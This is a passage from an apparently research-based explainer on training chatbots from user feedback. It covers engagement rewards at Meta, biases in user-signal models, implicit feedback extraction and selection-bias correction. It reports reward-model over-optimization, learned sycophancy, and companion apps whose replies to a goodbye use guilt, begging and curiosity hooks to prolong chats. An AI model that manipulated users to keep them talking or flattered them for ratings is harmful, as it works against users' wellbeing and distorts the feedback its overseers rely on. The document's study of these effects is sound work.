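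The table compares each of the eight public versions with the model then in use. A *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the reward model rated the new version's response above the old one's. The prompts came from either real users or Meta's internal testers. The ± figures are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
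|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
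| 14 (February) | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues summarise this as positive lift for seven of the eight models. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but the model without positive lift is different for each. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved significantly on both.

Some of the gains came mainly from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask the chatbot for pictures, and in a separate test this feature increased breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. Version 10 let the model add pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues name as the main source of that version's gain.

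The main reward came from annotators, who compared pairs of responses. Nie and colleagues found users' signals too noisy for this, even after heavy filtering, whereas they could control what the annotators judged and how. But the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. Version 11's success therefore shows that paid annotators can predict what will keep users talking, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the users were better off. Results improved on several of the paper's other checks. For example, the share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But scores on a basic programming test fell from 70.0% to 55.8% between versions 8 and 14, though scores on most other academic tests held steady.

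Version 12 failed because training had over-optimized it against the reward model. It won 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on internal prompts, and active users engaged with it less. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had moved into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and recommend keeping win rates below 65%.

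The gap between win rates on the two sets of prompts is a better warning than a win rate above the 65% limit. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but in their results version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' prompts and the largest breadth gain of any version. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did very well. No other version combined a high win rate on one set of prompts with a clear loss on the other.

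### Four biases in user-signal models

Meta's user-signal models predict replies, reactions and written comments. The models for replies and thumbs-ups ranked versions 7 to 12 in much the same order as the preference model did, but Nie and colleagues decided against using any user-signal model as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Their reasons were version 12's failure and four biases that a model could exploit.

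The first bias comes from delayed ratings. Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, then give one when they get a concrete answer. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore scores long answers above questions. In the syrup case, the question "Which strength is printed on the bottle?" would have prevented the double dose, but the parent would probably not have rated it. Meta counted a missing thumbs-up as a 0, which discouraged clarifying questions. Cursor had the opposite problem, with too many clarifying questions, because it did not penalize turns without an edit.

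People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a user-signal model can learn to reward pleasantries and flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. A model that predicts whether the user will continue has the reverse fault, because it can penalize pleasantries that end a conversation, such as the "glad to help" in the syrup conversation.

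The ratio of positive to negative labels also varies widely between uses of the chatbot. Meta gives romantic role-play and image requests as examples. A user-signal model can so predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the type of conversation, without learning anything about which responses are good.

The fourth bias is carry-over from earlier turns. If the user has been delighted for ten messages, the model predicts they will approve of the eleventh response almost regardless of its content.

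The effects of conversation type and the user's earlier mood would mostly cancel out if training compared only responses to the same message. But a response can change the type of conversation, for instance by turning a homework question into a flirtation. Comparing scores across prompts also causes problems. Meta's preference model, for example, gave lower scores in longer conversations. When the team selected prompts for difficulty, treating low average scores as a sign of it, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

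Correcting the reward model doesn't remove every effect of earlier turns. In one experiment, Meta's researchers deleted all emojis before scoring, so that the reward model couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of the conversation so far.

Meta kept a limited role for two of the signals. Its models write several responses to a prompt, the reward models score them, and the chatbot learns to imitate the top-ranked one. Predictions of whether the user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up count as additional scores in that ranking. This method exploits flaws in the predictions less than reinforcement learning does, because the chatbot can only learn from responses that an existing model wrote.

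### Prolonged goodbyes

A chatbot can get a user who has decided to leave to send another message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, neediness, curiosity or other emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this.

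The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages.

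| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| It asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
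| It exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics increased engagement, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers coded conversations in which people sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. One person told the chatbot to take care of itself, and another replied to the arm-grabbing with "weirdo..." Under Meta's ten-minute rule, each of these conversations would count as a success.

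The curiosity hook is the most worrying tactic for anyone who relies on engagement data. It produced by far the most extra messages and didn't measurably increase people's intention to quit. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook made them more curious, but their enjoyment after a 15-minute chat was about the same (56.8 out of 100 with the hook and 57.7 without). A company that compared session lengths with return rates would probably catch the begging and arm-grabbing, but might well conclude that users liked the hook.

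The paid participants said goodbye on instruction, so many may have had nowhere else to be, and intentions to quit a fictional app may not predict what people do. The audit also doesn't show why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to business models that depend on use. Training on engagement could produce these replies, but so could a prompt that asks for a clingy character, or a model's imitation of romantic fiction.

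### The case for engagement data, and the case against

The best argument for engagement signals is that they cover every user. In the earlier example, 1,000 people received a response and 40 rated it, but all 1,000 either wrote back within ten minutes or didn't. An average based on replies would therefore have about a fifth of the random error of one based on ratings. Users don't have to do anything extra, and shy or busy people count as much as enthusiasts. A drop in engagement can also reveal a broken release within days, long before enough complaints arrive to make the cause clear.

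Behaviour can be more informative than stated opinion. eBay shoppers' searches, for example, were more useful for training a translation model than their star ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) examined people choosing between two responses side by side. The time they spent looking at each response, or pointing at it with the mouse, was among the most useful clues to their choice, because people tended to linger on the one they liked. These clues were more useful than the length of the responses, which is often the strongest feature in ordinary reward models. As the word "secretly" in the title suggests, one objection to using such signals is that people usually don't know they are giving an opinion when they move a mouse, as they do when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

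The argument against relying on engagement signals is that they measure activity rather than the quality of conversations, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. With a million users, Meta can measure a 2% rise in activity accurately and still not know whether those users had better conversations or just more pictures. Training on these signals makes the problem worse. A user's reply is already weak evidence that the chatbot's response was good, and it becomes weaker once a developer rewards replies, because the chatbot can learn to get them with provocations and hooks.

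How far engagement signals can be trusted depends on whether the user later tests the result. A programmer who accepts bad code usually finds out and removes it, so retained edits are a defensible reward as long as somebody looks for hacks like Composer's. In a social chat there is often no later test, and the user may be slow to notice that an evening went badly. There, engagement is most useful as a warning when it falls. When it rises, the developer still has to find out why, and the easiest way is to read a sample of the additional messages. If a new version gets 10% more replies but most of the extra ones amount to "what is it?" or "I really have to go", it shouldn't replace the old one.

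## Reading the user's next message

Many people who are unhappy with a chatbot's answer write back. A reply such as "No, I meant the 2019 model" shows why the answer failed, which a thumbs-down doesn't. This implicit feedback is scattered among ordinary requests, so developers use another language model to find it.

Most of the research relies on two public collections of logs. WildChat holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT models, which people could use for free if they shared their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots, so more of its users are testing a model than doing real work.

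### Finding and sorting the remarks

The usual scheme comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). The table gives its five categories, with invented examples of how the parent with the syrup might have replied to the dosage answer. The counts are for 101 real remarks that the researchers found by hand in 223 LMSYS conversations.

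| Category | What the user does | Example | Remarks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | "I need the dose for the bottle I described" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and says how to fix it | "No, my syrup is the stronger one" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Points out an error and leaves it at that | "That can't be right" | 13 |
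| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Is that per dose or per day?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | Approves or says thank you | "Thanks, that's really clear" | 9 |

To extract such remarks, a developer gives a language model the whole conversation and a description of the categories, and asks it to copy each user remark that fits one. A short program then discards any quotation that doesn't occur in the user's messages, because models sometimes invent quotations. Each remaining remark becomes an unpaired label on the response just before it.

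The categories proved necessary. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked the model only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693, none of which matched the remarks that people had found. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before the chatbot had answered.

Even with the categories, the model was right about only 58 of the 134 remarks it picked out, a precision of 43%. Its recall was 58%. Some of its errors are debatable. One user, after hearing how the chatbot worked, asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified this as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question. Applied to the whole LMSYS collection, the method extracted 173,859 remarks, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise.

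Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. Their improved prompt for GPT-4o-mini reached a precision of 61% but found only 36% of the feedback. A current model would probably do better, though people don't fully agree on the right labels. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, and their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its category.

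Extraction can find only what users write, and many dissatisfied users write nothing that shows it. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. GPT-5.1 tried to identify those answers from the user's next message alone. It scored 25.9% on a measure where random guessing gets 17.8% and a perfect detector gets 100%, and small classifiers trained for the task reached about 33%. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was also given the chatbot's answer, apparently because it sometimes mistook a change of topic for annoyance. It made this mistake with a satisfied programmer who had pasted in the next line of code.

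Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average. On inspection, some users were thanking the chatbot for not refusing an improper request, and others were encouraging it to break its rules. A developer who trains on all praise will therefore sometimes reward the chatbot for complying with improper requests.

### When the user changes their mind

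Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets a decent carbonara and writes "make it vegan". Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a similar remark as an example of what the extraction classifies as a correction. But the first message didn't mention diet, so the carbonara wasn't a mistake. If the developer records a 0 for it, a reward model learns that a good carbonara recipe is bad. If the developer trains a model to give the vegan version in reply to the original question, that model learns to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

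One remedy is to ask a language model whether the remark would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with real complaints, 47.9% passed. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions judged 86.1% correct. So roughly half of the apparent complaints were about one user's taste or circumstances, and a developer who skips this check will train a general model on them.

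In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split any message that makes several points, then sort each point into one of three groups instead of two. A "Fix" is something that every valid answer to the original request needed. A "Spec" is an optional refinement that fits the request, and "Null" covers new, unclear or conflicting demands. "Make it vegan" is a Spec after a plain request for pasta, but it would be a Fix if the user had begun by saying they were vegan. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, while Specs train a separate component that decides whether a similar refinement suits the current request.

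The boundary can be hard to draw. In Saito and colleagues' data, one dissatisfied user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and replied to the draft with "SHORTER". The user may have thought of a new requirement on seeing the draft, or the draft may have been too long for any Instagram bio.

Users also contradict themselves without noticing, such as by asking for a vegan menu and later for parmesan on top. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), models had to sort follow-up messages into hidden conflicts, open revisions and normal dialogue. Their average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 52%, and they often mistook hidden conflicts for normal dialogue. With such a mistake in the training data, a later complaint about the parmesan would count against a response that did what the user asked.

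### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn more from the wording of a complaint than from the fact alone that a user complained. They took questions whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once given only the question and once given the original answer and the complaint as well.

A reward model then compared the two. On LMSYS, the version that used the complaint won 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. On WildChat, the rates were 44% and 9%. The researchers also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. They tested both models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on WildBench, whose real requests are about five times as long. The table gives the results for training on WildChat. Higher scores are better, and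 the two tests use different scales.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random questions, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Questions that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Questions that drew complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

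Training on the complaints gave the best results of any training data on the short questions but the worst on the long ones, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. With LMSYS data, the results on long questions were similar, but only Vicuna improved on the short ones. Mistral's large improvements over its untrained version come mostly from imitating a stronger model, since training on random questions produced them too.

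Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. Complaints that applied to only one user could produce this effect. The researchers did not remove them, and the model learned from each one to add something the user hadn't asked for in the question.

### The reply

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that the feedback was useful and that the evaluation had hidden this. They asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

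But a language model used to judge which of two answers was better usually picked the revision made without the complaint. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

The best evidence for the reply comes from the experiment with planted errors, such as the faulty database command, because the researchers knew what a correct revision had to change. A simulated user complained with varying amounts of detail.

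| What the complaint contained | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "wrong" helped a little, presumably because it made the model recheck its answer. The judge chose an original answer over a copy that differed only in the planted error at least 96% of the time. But when the large model had rewritten both answers and only one rewrite was free of the error, the judge chose that one just 54.6% of the time. Revisions made without a complaint contained more style changes, which seem to have interfered with the judge's comparisons.

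The figures from real conversations are less reliable. An automated scorer read each complaint and checked whether the revision had dealt with it. One of the two revisions came from a model that had been given the same complaint, so the test partly measures whether a model follows instructions. If the user was mistaken, a revision that introduced the user's error could pass. When people checked 63 of the scorer's verdicts on real conversations, their agreement with it was low (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, so this doesn't prove that most were wrong. But it makes the 70% and 89% figures uncertain, along with the judge's 34%, which depends on the same verdicts.

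The reply also doesn't refute all of the original result. The earlier study included the complaint in half of the reward model's comparisons, and the model still didn't prefer the answers that used it. The reply used only complaints that applied to all users, so its data was cleaner than what Liu and colleagues had. It also trained no models, so it can't show why training on complaints lowered the WildBench scores. It does establish that a complaint helps a model repair an answer, and that an automated judge can miss the repair. Training a model on the filtered complaints and testing it on tasks with checkable answers would help to settle whether learning from many such repairs improves its first answers.

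### What models gained from training on follow-up messages

In the first training results, most of the improvement came from examples of the right kind of text, as with eBay's five-star translations, and had little to do with the feedback. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 8,000 responses that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78% of the time. A model trained on randomly chosen chats reached 75%.

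In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned follow-up messages into paired data. By their count, 26.5% of user messages in WildChat are retries with some feedback, and 1.25% express praise. For each retry, they had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its earlier answer in line with the feedback, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. This supplies the second response that a preference pair needs, but the preference is inferred, since no user compared the two.

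An automated judge that knew each user's chat history preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Training on rewrites made without the feedback raised the rate to 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained. Ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

Most of the benefit depended on using reward models to filter out poor examples. In a separate comparison, the gain was 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 without it. If automated scorers miss genuine repairs, as the 2026 reply argues, the filter may also discard some of the best examples. Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, using simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution. The simulated users located these mistakes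 using expert annotations, which real users don't have.

A different method avoids rewriting altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's follow-up and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its earlier answer. For the $i$-th word or word fragment $y_i$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

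where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the follow-up message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. Training makes words with a positive $A_i$ more likely and words with a negative one less likely. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that they had said YES or NO only. Once the model has seen the complaint, the superfluous words look improbable, so training discourages them and leaves the "YES" alone.

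With 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback, this method raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions from 14.0 to 15.5. With unselected conversations, its win rate rose only to 50.7% and its score on the hard questions fell slightly, to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate rose much more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on the hard questions also fell.

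The method mostly ignores follow-ups on unrelated subjects, because they barely change the probabilities, but it does respond when users change their minds. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" received strongly negative signals. If a user replied "make it vegan" to a recipe, the word "bacon" would presumably receive them too. This is useful if each user has a personal version of the model. In tests with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 95% of the time after 200 exchanges. In a shared model, one person's taste would affect other people's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish sincere users from those who want to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

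Follow-up messages can also train a reward model. For *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues sorted WildChat follow-ups by how satisfied the user seemed, dropped the neutral ones and kept 186,000 labels. The resulting reward model was better than larger conventional ones at choosing correct answers over polished but wrong ones, but worse than most on RewardBench, a widely used general test. Llama-3.1-8B's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when the reward model scored new answers throughout training, but only to 58.6 when it scored a fixed set of answers collected beforehand.

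The labels depend heavily on interpretation. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of satisfaction, whereas the five-category scheme counts a request for clarification as a complaint. A question like "Is that per dose or per day?" could reasonably be labeled as either satisfaction or a complaint.

A small number of bad labels can also make a reward model much worse. The researchers found 572 complaints about justified refusals, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. The correction raised the share of test cases in which a smaller version of the reward model favoured the proper refusal of a sensitive request from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also lowered the model's score for favouring helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%. A developer who corrects complaints about refusals should therefore test both kinds of request, because the chatbot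 may otherwise start refusing harmless ones again, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

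## Correcting for who responds and when

Ratings, flags and follow-up messages come only from people who chose to send them, and those people may differ from everyone else. To judge a chatbot by its feedback, a developer has to estimate what the users who gave none thought. This is hard because the developer can't tell from the log alone how the two groups differ.

### Why a skewed response matters more than a low one

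Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 responses, of which 80% are good, and users are satisfied with exactly the good ones. If every user had the same 0.8% chance of rating a response, there would be about 640 thumbs-ups and 160 thumbs-downs. The positivity rate would be 80%, give or take 3 points, which matches the true share of good responses even though more than 99% of responses went unrated.

Now suppose that satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 2%.

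| Users | Responses | Chance of rating | Ratings in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 thumbs-ups |
| Dissatisfied | 20,000 | 2% | 400 thumbs-downs |

The log still contains 800 ratings, but 50% of them are positive. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't correct the error. If everyone became ten times as likely to rate, the log would contain 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative ratings, and the company's estimate would be more precise but just as wrong.

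If the company then moves the thumbs-up button and satisfied users become twice as likely to press it, the log will contain 800 thumbs-ups and 400 thumbs-downs. The share of positive ratings rises to 67%, even though the model hasn't changed.

If $q$ is the share of users who are satisfied, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-ups}}{\text{thumbs-downs}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}.$$

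In the example, satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied ones by 4 to 1 but are a quarter as likely to rate, so the log contains equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two response rates, because their overall level cancels out.

The formula also shows that an A/B test can measure relative improvement if users' rating habits stay the same. Suppose a new version raises the share of good responses from 80% to 85%. The log will then contain 425 thumbs-ups and 300 thumbs-downs per 100,000 responses, so positivity rises from 50% to 59%, which exaggerates the 5-point improvement. But the ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs rises by a factor of 1.42, and so does the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users. The test doesn't reveal how good either version is, and the comparison fails if the new version changes people's rating habits, for instance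 because its mistakes are more infuriating.

### Who responds in practice

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) put the feedback rate in deployed language-model products at 0.5% to 5% and report that some topics attract 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others. In one product, the raw feedback implied that 34% of responses were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. The figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% depends on the correction being right.

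Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of both rated and unrated BlenderBot messages, which allows a more direct check. Users rated about 3.9% of the 2.7 million messages, and 48% of those ratings were thumbs-ups. The crowdworkers' judgments, extrapolated to all the messages, suggest that about 82% were good, and that users rated 6.8% of the bad messages and 3.3% of the good ones.

Users' choice of which messages to rate explains less than half of the gap between 48% and 82%. Crowdworkers approved of about 68% of the messages that users had rated, so this selection accounts for about 14 points. The other 20 points come from users and crowdworkers disagreeing about the same messages, and correcting for response rates would not remove them.

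Satisfied people are sometimes keener to respond than dissatisfied ones. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey of users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. Of the 5,400 people in the main sample, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, 78% said the same of songs they hated, and 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about.

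The participants then rated ten songs chosen at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer than among the ratings the same people had chosen to give. This was partly because the station played songs to suit each listener's taste. The survey itself doesn't seem to have made people harsher. About 1,700 ratings were for songs the same person had rated before, and the two scores mostly agreed.

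The radio listeners were volunteers and may not behave like chatbot users. But the pattern is plausible for chatbots too, because people have little reason to rate a merely adequate answer. It also means a developer can't assume that raw ratings understate satisfaction. About 80% of ratings on Claude are positive, but a developer can't tell from that figure whether users who didn't rate were more or less happy than those who did.

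### Weighting each rating by its propensity

If a satisfied user has a 0.5% chance of leaving a rating, each thumbs-up stands for about 200 satisfied users. *Inverse-propensity weighting* therefore weights each rating by one divided by the chance that the user would leave it. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to systems that recommend films and products, where people also choose what to rate.

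For a chatbot, let $y_i$ be 1 if the user was satisfied with response $i$ and 0 if not. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the user rated it and 0 if not, and let $p_i$ be the probability of a rating. With $N$ responses in total, the estimated share of satisfied users is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,y_i}{p_i}.$$

Since $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, $R_i/p_i$ averages 1. Each term therefore averages $y_i$, and the estimate equals the true share on average. In the example, 400 thumbs-ups divided by 0.005 gives 80,000 satisfied users out of 100,000, or 80%.

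The estimate is right on average but can be unstable, because a few ratings carry so much weight. Chance alone could easily raise or lower the number of thumbs-ups by 40, and because each one stands for 200 users, that would shift the estimate by 8 points. A common remedy is to divide by the total weight of all the ratings instead of by $N$. The 400 thumbs-downs stand for 50 users each, or 20,000 in total, so the estimate is 80,000 / (80,000 + 20,000), which is still 80%. The margin of error falls to about 2 points, but the method introduces what Schnabel and colleagues describe as a small bias.

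They tested both versions on a complete set of film ratings, of which they revealed about 5%. The chance of revealing a rating depended on its score, so that few low ratings were revealed. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first had the larger average error, 0.102 stars against 0.026. Measured on the revealed ratings alone, its error appeared smaller, 0.011 against 0.173, because those ratings included so few one-star films. Both weighted estimates matched the true errors almost exactly.

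Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities in this test because they had set them. A chatbot company doesn't know them, and they depend on whether users were satisfied, which is what the company is trying to find out. It can count the satisfied users who pressed thumbs-up but not those who didn't. All four situations below would produce 400 thumbs-ups and 400 thumbs-downs from 100,000 responses.

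| Satisfied users | Rate at which they respond | Rate at which dissatisfied users respond |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.42% | 8% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.5% |

The weighting also requires every response to have some chance of being rated. It cannot correct for conversations in which users cannot give ratings, such as Gemini's temporary chats.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

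Morandi and Viswanathan describe this as a problem with two equations and three unknowns, and try to solve it by making an assumption about how people use the buttons. They took responses that GPT-4 had already scored, with 62.5% rated good, and simulated users who rated some of them. The share of users who left ratings varied by topic, and in some topics dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

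| Method | Estimated share of good responses |
|---|---|
| Raw positivity | 26.2% |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 37.9% |
| Model that assumes typical rating habits | 54.8% (95% interval 37.6% to 72.0%) |

The third method assumes that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with wide margins around both figures. In 50 simulations, its interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide. Correcting for a bias that isn't there can also make the estimate worse. When the researchers removed the effect of satisfaction on response rates, the method was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for raw positivity.

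The simulation also favoured the method, because satisfied users' response rates ranged from 2% to 12%, with the assumed 7% at the midpoint. For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting both assumed response rates from dashboard counts by supposing that about half of all the chatbot's responses are good. In the running example, this gives both groups a response rate of 0.8% and returns an estimate of 50%. The shortcut centres the estimate on 50% whatever the counts are, because the supposed quality is built into the assumed rates.

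They argue that this isn't circular because the margins are wide enough to cover any true quality from 30% to 70%. But the product they cite as motivation had an estimated quality of 83%, which is outside that range. Their other suggestion, to check the result against a small set of responses that people have judged, is much safer.

Copying is even harder to correct for, because there is no equivalent of a thumbs-down. If users copy 10% of responses to some kind of question, they may like half of the responses and copy a fifth of those, or like a fifth and copy half. Wang and colleagues train one model to predict whether the user liked a response and another to predict whether the user would act on it, then use both to estimate how likely it is that the user liked each uncopied response.

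In simulations on one dataset, ordinary inverse-propensity weighting explained 5.5% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 11.8% when every uncopied response was treated as bad. The weighting did slightly better than this uncorrected approach on two other datasets. The new method did best on all three, explaining 31.1% of the variation on the first. Wang and colleagues prove that the new method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but the proof doesn't show that a developer can estimate those probabilities correctly from copying data alone.

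### Asking a random sample of users

The company can learn much more by choosing at random whom to ask. Suppose it picks 5,000 responses at random and asks each user, "Did this answer help?" If 2,000 reply and 1,600 of them say yes, the best guess is that 80% of users are satisfied. The company can then use its ordinary log to calculate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. About 80,000 satisfied users produced 400 thumbs-ups, so they respond 0.5% of the time, and the 20,000 dissatisfied users respond 2% of the time. The company can use these rates to weight later ratings until it changes the buttons or has reason to think users' habits have changed.

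The true share of satisfied users could still be anywhere from 32%, if all 3,000 people who ignored the question were dissatisfied, to 92%, if all of them were satisfied, though neither extreme is likely. A second request to some of the 3,000 would narrow the range, and comparing late replies with early ones gives a rough idea of how the rest might have answered. The question should also be short and easy to answer, because each reply reduces the uncertainty.

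If users are asked for feedback straight after an answer, a parent who was told to give double the correct dose of syrup will be asked before they have discovered the error. Asking a random half of the sample a day later would catch some errors that people notice only after acting on the advice, but fewer would reply, and those who had stopped using the chatbot might never see the question.

A small random sample can supplement the larger log. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of randomly collected ratings to correct a propensity model trained on a large, self-selected set. Some evidence also suggests that random ratings are more useful individually. In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), models predicted music ratings more accurately when trained on randomly collected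 ratings, even though there were far fewer of them. But each model was tested on the same kind of ratings it was trained on, and random ratings may be easier to predict because so few of them are high.

### Having experts label unrated responses

Experts can judge the responses that users didn't rate. In the running example, 99,200 responses have no rating. If experts check a random 1,000 of these and find 802 good, then about 80% of the unrated responses are good, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Including the 800 rated responses hardly changes the overall percentage.

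This avoids the problem of users who don't reply, but it doesn't measure whether users were satisfied. An expert would mark the 12 ml answer as wrong even though the parent who received it was satisfied. The expert's verdict is usually more valuable as training data. A company that collects both judgments for the same responses can also find the answers that users liked but experts rejected, where training on user approval is most dangerous.

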